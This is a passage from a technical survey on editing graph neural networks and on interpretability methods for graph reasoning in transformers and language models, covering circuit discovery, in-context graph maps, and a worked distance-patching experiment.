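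For the GCN on Cora, GRE+ reduced the drop in accuracy from 5.0 points to 0.6. On Amazon Photo, it reduced the drop only from 65.1 points to 43.9, which would still ruin the model. One likely reason is that a trained network is already near a minimum of its training loss. The gradient there is small and is a poor guide to how fast the loss will rise as the weights move away. That rate depends on curvature, which is why CrispEdit, the language-model editor that avoids sensitive directions in weight space, measures it.

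The published GCN results for Reddit and ogbn-arxiv appear to be swapped for the new methods. Accuracy after the edit plus the reported loss should equal the starting accuracy, but the sums are 70% for Reddit and 96% for ogbn-arxiv, each roughly the starting accuracy of the other dataset. As published, the figures suggest that rewiring did more damage on Reddit than plain gradient descent. If they were swapped, rewiring helped the GCN on both datasets.

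The two remedies work together. When GRE+ was applied to the added MLP on the Amazon Computers dataset, all edits succeeded, compared with 78% for ordinary gradient descent, and accuracy fell by only 0.5 points. Repeated edits remain difficult. Over a sequence of edits, EGNN's accuracy loss for GraphSAGE on ogbn-arxiv grew from 0.64 points after the first edit to as much as 20, and GRE+'s loss for the GCN on Amazon Photo reached 65 points.

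None of these editors locates the computation that went wrong before changing the model. Doing so could allow a more targeted edit. In the reachability shortcut, for example, raising the constant in the formula from 2.6463 to 5.854 would move the cut-off from a distance of about 9 to 20. This would change the labels only of nodes with internal distances between 9 and 20, and would leave the distance predictions unchanged. He and colleagues did not try this edit, and few networks will have a circuit simple enough to allow it.

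## Carrying methods and findings from graph models to language models

As of December 2026, there seems to be no published editing method that was developed on a graph transformer and then tested on a language model. The closest is GLAME, from *Knowledge Graph Enhanced Large Language Model Editing* (2024), which uses a graph neural network inside an editor for language models. For each edit, GLAME collects related facts from an external knowledge graph, encodes them with the graph network, and trains that network until its output works as the edit's target value. It then writes the value into an MLP, much as ROME does, so the editing method itself came from language models.

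A circuit is a graph, so researchers have applied graph-learning tools to circuits. They have also given graph problems to language-style transformers. This keeps the architecture close to a language model's and lets researchers calculate the right answer.

### Training a graph network to find circuits

ACDC and attribution patching start from scratch for each model and task. In *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?*, Tan, Maynard and colleagues (2026) instead trained a graph neural network on known circuits and used it to predict circuits in new cases. They call this Graph Circuit Learning (GCL).

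Their reason for using a graph network is that edges interact. Suppose the metric is the product $ab$, with $a = b = 1$ on the clean prompt, and two edges carry $a$ and $b$. Corrupting either edge sets its value to 0 and lowers the metric by 1. Adding the two effects predicts a drop of 2, but corrupting both edges also lowers the metric by only 1. If two edges change the input of the same component by small amounts $\Delta m_1$ and $\Delta m_2$, the gap between the joint effect and the sum of the separate ones is approximately

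$$\Delta m_1^\top\, Q\, \Delta m_2,$$

where $Q$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the metric with respect to that input. EAP uses only first derivatives, so it leaves this term out.

GCL turns each edge of the computation graph into a node and links two of these nodes if one edge leads into the other. Each node starts with the same kind of activations and gradients that EAP uses. Message passing then lets the score of one edge depend on the edges around it.

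Nobody can certify the correct circuit of an ordinary language model, so Tan and colleagues used small transformers trained to implement known programs. They used 25 cases for training and tuning, then tested GCL on 16 unseen cases. Its median score for ranking circuit edges above other edges was 0.946, compared with 0.926 without message passing, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

A method can score high on this measure and still make many mistakes. The median circuit contained 5.7% of the edges, or about 15 in a graph of 262. At a score of 0.946, an average of 13 wrong edges would rank above each correct one. Tan and colleagues therefore also tested the methods when each could choose no more edges than the true circuit has. The table gives median precision (the share of chosen edges that were correct) and median recall (the share of the circuit that the method found).

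| Method | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| GCL | 0.534 | 0.462 |
| GCL without message passing | 0.381 | 0.300 |
| PGExplainer, adapted | 0.500 | 0.487 |
| ACDC | 0.708 | 0.562 |
| EAP | 0.600 | 0.586 |
| EAP-IG | 0.583 | 0.583 |

Message passing clearly helped, but all three established methods did better. EAP also needs about as many model runs as GCL, so there is little practical reason to switch yet.

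PGExplainer is the clearest example of an interpretability tool moving from graph models to transformers. The original trains a small network to mask edges of an input graph while preserving a graph network's prediction. The adapted version masks edges of a transformer's computation graph instead and needs no known circuits for training. Neither it nor GCL has yet been tested on an ordinary language model. The largest test graph had 1,520 edges, compared with about 32,000 in GPT-2 small.

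### Comparing patching results as graphs

A graph kernel measures how similar two graphs are, for example by counting the small patterns they share. *Patch-Effect Graph Kernels for LLM Interpretability* (Fernandez-Boullon and Olivieri, 2026) uses graph kernels to compare patching results from GPT-2 small. Each node in its graphs is a residual-stream state at one layer and position. An edge's weight is the correlation between its two nodes' patching effects across prompts, and each node keeps its five strongest outgoing edges.

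They then trained a classifier to tell which prompt set a graph came from. One comparison used two ways of corrupting indirect object prompts that left different numbers of each name in the text, and another balanced those numbers. A harder test used four prompt sets from three task families.

| Information given to the classifier | Two sets, unbalanced | Two sets, balanced | Four sets |
|---|---|---|---|
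| Surface cues in the prompt | 1.000 | 0.550 | 0.763 |
| Raw patching effects | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.758 |
| Signs of individual graph edges | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.729 |
| Small patterns in the graph | 0.912 | 1.000 | 0.594 |
| Chance | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.250 |

Turning the data into a graph never improved on the raw patching effects, and in two of the three tests the classifier did not need the model's internal states. The balanced test rules out the simplest surface cue, but its training and test graphs still come from the same two kinds of corruption, so it does not show that the graphs would identify a new task.

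Fernandez-Boullon and Olivieri also checked some edges by patching pairs of nodes. Strongly correlated pairs influenced the later node more than random pairs did (0.373 against 0.122), but they did not clearly carry more of an effect to the model's output (0.018 against 0.073, with wide variation). An edge in one of these graphs is therefore a candidate circuit edge that path patching would still have to confirm.

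### Transformers that read a graph as text

In *Uncovering Graph Reasoning in Decoder-only Transformers with Circuit Tracing*, Dai, Lo and colleagues (2025) trained five-layer GPT-2-style models on graphs written as lists of edges. Given the edges 1–2, 2–3, 3–1 and 2–4, a model asked for a path from 1 to 4 should write 1, 2, 4. They trained cross-layer transcoders and drew attribution graphs, as Ameisen and colleagues had done for language models.

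They identified two processes in these graphs. In one, *token merging*, the model combined the tokens of relevant edges. For example, to continue a path from 4 to 7, it merged the edges 4–5 and 5–7 and predicted 5. Much of this merging happened in the first two layers for sparser graphs, while the model relied more on layer 3 for denser ones.

*Structural memorisation* means that the model also recalls edges from training. Each training example showed part of a larger graph. When the larger graph had ten nodes, the models learned all of it before they learned to use only the edges in the prompt. Given a single node and no edges, they could name its neighbours. In models with a width of 192 dimensions, the initial token vectors already held all the neighbours, while in models with a width of 96 this information was spread more evenly over the layers.

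The evidence for both processes comes mainly from the attribution graphs, without interventions to confirm them. Memorisation still matters for editing, because the same answer can come from a memorised edge, which is stored in the weights, or from an edge in the prompt, which exists only in activations. *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (2025) warns against applying conclusions about one setting to the other.

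Researchers can know the right answer to a graph task without knowing which algorithm the model uses to find it. *Spectral Journey* (2025) reports that two-layer models learned to find shortest paths with high accuracy, but apparently not by a textbook method such as Bellman–Ford. Their token embeddings correlated strongly with eigenvectors of a matrix describing how the graph's edges connect. A search for Bellman–Ford distances in such a model could fail even though the model solves the task.

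### A graph learned from the prompt

Large language models can infer the structure of a graph without training on it. Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *ICLR*, assigned unrelated words to the nodes of a graph, such as a 4×4 grid, and gave Llama 3.1 8B the sequence of words from a random walk on it. After about a thousand words, the model puts roughly 90% of its probability on valid next words. Its average states for the 16 words form a grid when projected into two dimensions.

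*In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits* (Arditi, 2026) proposes that the model chooses the next word using induction circuits, a simpler mechanism than consulting this internal map. These circuits look up what followed earlier occurrences of the current word and predict it again. In a random walk, any word that followed the current word earlier is a valid neighbour. Switching off the 32 strongest induction heads cut the probability on valid words from about 0.90 to 0.40, while switching off 32 random heads only lowered it to 0.85.

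The map could be a by-product of attention heads that copy information from the previous word, which in a random walk is always a neighbour. For example, suppose four words in a chain, 1–2–3–4, start with unit vectors at right angles to each other. If we add to each vector the average of its neighbours' original vectors, the dot products of word 1's new vector with those of words 2, 3 and 4 are 1.5, 0.5 and 0. Similarity now falls with distance along the chain, although no step computed distance. Arditi concedes that this does not explain why the grid appears only late in the text.

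*In context learning representations, byproduct or mechanism?* (Ransome, 2026) tested whether the map affects performance by removing the three dimensions that contained most of it. Performance fell from 89.4% to 69.5%, whereas removing three random dimensions left it at 89.7%. So the model uses this part of its state but still performs fairly well without it.

Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026) used patching and steering to investigate the same question in *Belief or Circuitry?*. They gave Llama 3.1 8B pairs of prompts, one a walk on a grid and the other a walk on a ring, both ending with the same word. They then copied the last position's state from the grid run into the ring run and measured what fraction of the grid run's preference for grid neighbours this restored.

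| Layer patched | Effect |
|---|---|
| 16 | 0.598 |
| 26 | 0.860 |
| 30 | 0.987 |

The last figure is nearly guaranteed, because almost no computation remains after layer 30 of a 32-layer model. The result at layer 16 is more informative. Patching in late layers also favoured grid neighbours whose connection to the current word had never appeared in the ring prompt. Kowalyshyn and colleagues take this as evidence against simple copying. But the grid prompt had 1,400 words and the grid only 24 edges, so each edge appeared about 58 times on average, and the state copied from that prompt could already contain those connections.

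Their steering vector was the difference between the mean grid state and the mean ring state, computed on separate prompts. Adding it at five times its original size produced 0.449 of the full change. A random vector of the same length produced 0.019, and a vector computed from shuffled labels produced −0.006. The model therefore has a usable direction for "grid rather than ring". That direction had much less effect on particular edges missing from the prompt, so it is not a full map.

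*Context Structure Reshapes the Representational Geometry of Language Models* (2026) describes a better test of inference. Each node of a hidden grid could produce any of four words, and the test sequences included pairs of words that had never appeared together. The model still predicted these pairs, which a circuit that only repeats observed pairs could not do.

A model may be unable to use the map for other tasks even when the map is present. In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) call a representation inert in a given context if it plays no causal role in the response. The four open-weight models they tested continued a walk well when it was part of the model's own response. They did much worse when the walk was in the user's message and a few tokens separated it from the answer, although the map was equally clear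 in both cases.

In another task, the models saw examples of a rule such as "move two steps down the grid" and had to apply it to a new word. Their best accuracy on the 4×4 grid was about 40%. Some exceeded 75% when the prompt included coordinates, so they could often learn the rule itself.

### How the input format changes the depth

A graph transformer's designer chooses how to turn a graph into tokens. Bechler-Speicher, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Tokenization*, proved that this choice can change how many layers a computation needs. They compared three kinds of token:

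- **Adjacency tokens** list a node's neighbours.
- **Random-walk tokens** give the probability that a random walk from a node is back there after 1, 2, 3 or more steps.
- **Spectral tokens** use the eigenvectors and eigenvalues of the graph's Laplacian, a matrix built from its connections.

Detecting a walk of $k$ steps that returns to its start takes only a constant number of layers with random-walk tokens, because the answer is already in the input. With adjacency tokens, the number of layers must grow at least in proportion to $\log k$, assuming a standard conjecture in complexity theory. Intuitively, each layer can join two shorter walks, so building an eight-step walk from single steps takes three layers.

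Under a similar conjecture, a model with adjacency tokens needs depth at least proportional to $\log n$ to decide whether a graph of $n$ nodes is connected. In experiments, a one-layer model with spectral tokens solved this task at every size tested, while models with adjacency tokens fell to near chance at 128 nodes and above. Extra layers cannot always make up for a poor token format. For example, a graph that can be drawn without crossing edges and one that cannot can have identical random-walk tokens, so no model could tell them apart from those tokens.

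A variable might therefore be in the input of one graph transformer and appear only in the fifth layer of another. A researcher has no reason to expect it at the same relative depth in a language model, which receives the graph as sentences. The proofs do not cover graphs written as sentences, but the format also matters for language models. *Language-encoded network topology enables large language models to reason about complex networks* (2026) reports that small language models did poorly with direct listings of a network and better with descriptions of each node's structural role.

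### Obstacles at each step

Causal masking complicates tracing and editing. Suppose a prompt lists the road B–C before the road A–B. The model computes its state at "C" without information about the road A–B, so that state cannot hold the distance from A to C. Bellman–Ford updates every node in each round, but a left-to-right model cannot update the state at an earlier mention of a node. The researcher therefore has to trace every mention, and an edit may work at some mentions and fail at others.

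Word order complicates tracing and testing. Reordering a prompt's sentences may change a language model's answers, even if the graph described is the same. Connected nodes also tend to appear close together in the text, so a probe for graph distance might only be measuring text distance. *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance* (2026) deals with the same confound in grammar by comparing distance in the syntax tree with distance in the sentence.

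Superposition would make circuits harder to separate and edits less specific. *H-Probes* (2026) used a probe to read tree distances from Qwen-family models. Giving the probe more dimensions, up to 50, made it more accurate, but removing those dimensions then disturbed more of the model's other outputs.

The lack of a known correct algorithm for language models mainly affects circuit extraction. He et al. could compare their ten-connection circuit with a theoretical prediction. With a language model, researchers have to consider several algorithms and find interventions for which those algorithms predict different answers.

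Open-ended outputs make both tracing and testing harder. A graph network gives one number per node, but a language model might answer "5", "five kilometres" or "go through B". Tracing requires measuring the probability of a fixed token, but a test that accepts only that token will count some correct answers as failures.

### A worked case: finding and editing a distance

Shin, Jeong and Han studied a T5 encoder whose later layers refine a representation resembling the shortest-path distance between nodes. A researcher who has located this representation might want to show that the same method finds and edits a comparable one in a language model.

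The researcher should change one thing at a time when carrying a method over to language models. This means choosing the method's settings on the graph transformer, keeping them for a small left-to-right transformer trained on edge lists, and only then trying a large language model. If the method fails on the small model, causal masking or the new input format is a likely cause. If it fails only on the large one, the researcher can check whether concepts overlap or the model uses a different algorithm.

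Researchers should check that the model can give the right distance on new graphs without first writing out its reasoning. The prompts should vary the names and the order of the sentences so that the model can't infer the answer from either.

A researcher can try to decode the distance between two nodes using the design in *LLMs Think with DAGs* (2026). It predicts the distance from the absolute difference of the nodes' states, and compares the result with probes given only the nodes, only the words, or shuffled labels. The researcher should also add text distance and Arditi's neighbour mixing as baselines, since neighbour mixing can produce a map without computing any distances.

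**Swapping the distance and predicting the exact answer.** Four towns are connected by these roads: A–D is 1 km, D–B is 1 km, B–C is 3 km and A–C is 7 km. The shortest route from A to B is 2 km, so the shortest route from A to C is min(7, 2 + 3) = 5 km. The prompt lists the roads in that order and asks for the distance from A to C.

Now prepare two other prompts in which B is 6 km from A. In one, A–D is 5 km and D–B is 1 km. In the other, A–D is 1 km and D–B is 5 km. From each, copy the part of the state that supposedly holds B's distance into the original run, at the mention of B in "B–C". The answer depends on what that part really holds:

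| Content of the copied part | Answer, if D–B was 1 km | Answer, if D–B was 5 km |
|---|---|---|
| B's distance from A | 7 | 7 |
| The length of the last road to B | 5 | 7 |
| A number that the model repeats as its answer | 6 | 6 |
| Nothing the model uses | 5 | 5 |

Only the first row supports the claim. If both answers are 5, the model may have reached them another way, because the last position can attend directly to the first two roads. Blocking that attention would test this. Random directions and directions trained on shuffled distances should not produce the pattern in the first row.

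**Editing the variable by degrees.** Raising B's distance from 2 km to 3, 4 and 5 km should change the answer for C to 6, 7 and 7. The last answer stays at 7 because the direct road is then the shortest route. A direction that merely promotes larger numbers would probably raise the last answer to 8. The distance from A to D should stay at 1 km throughout.

All of this is steering, because the model computes these distances from the prompt and has no stored values to edit. Testing a weight edit of a single road requires a map that the model has memorised. The edit should then change every distance that depends on that road and no others.

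The researcher should test the edit on other forms of the prompt by reordering the roads, renaming the towns, adding text before the question, and asking which of two towns is nearer instead of asking for a number. Lepori and colleagues' results suggest that an intervention could work immediately after the map and fail a few tokens later.

A method that does not use the graph model provides a baseline for comparison. The obvious choice is the difference between the mean language-model states at short and long distances. If this baseline does as well on all these tests, the language model may well have a distance variable, but the graph transformer was not needed to find it.
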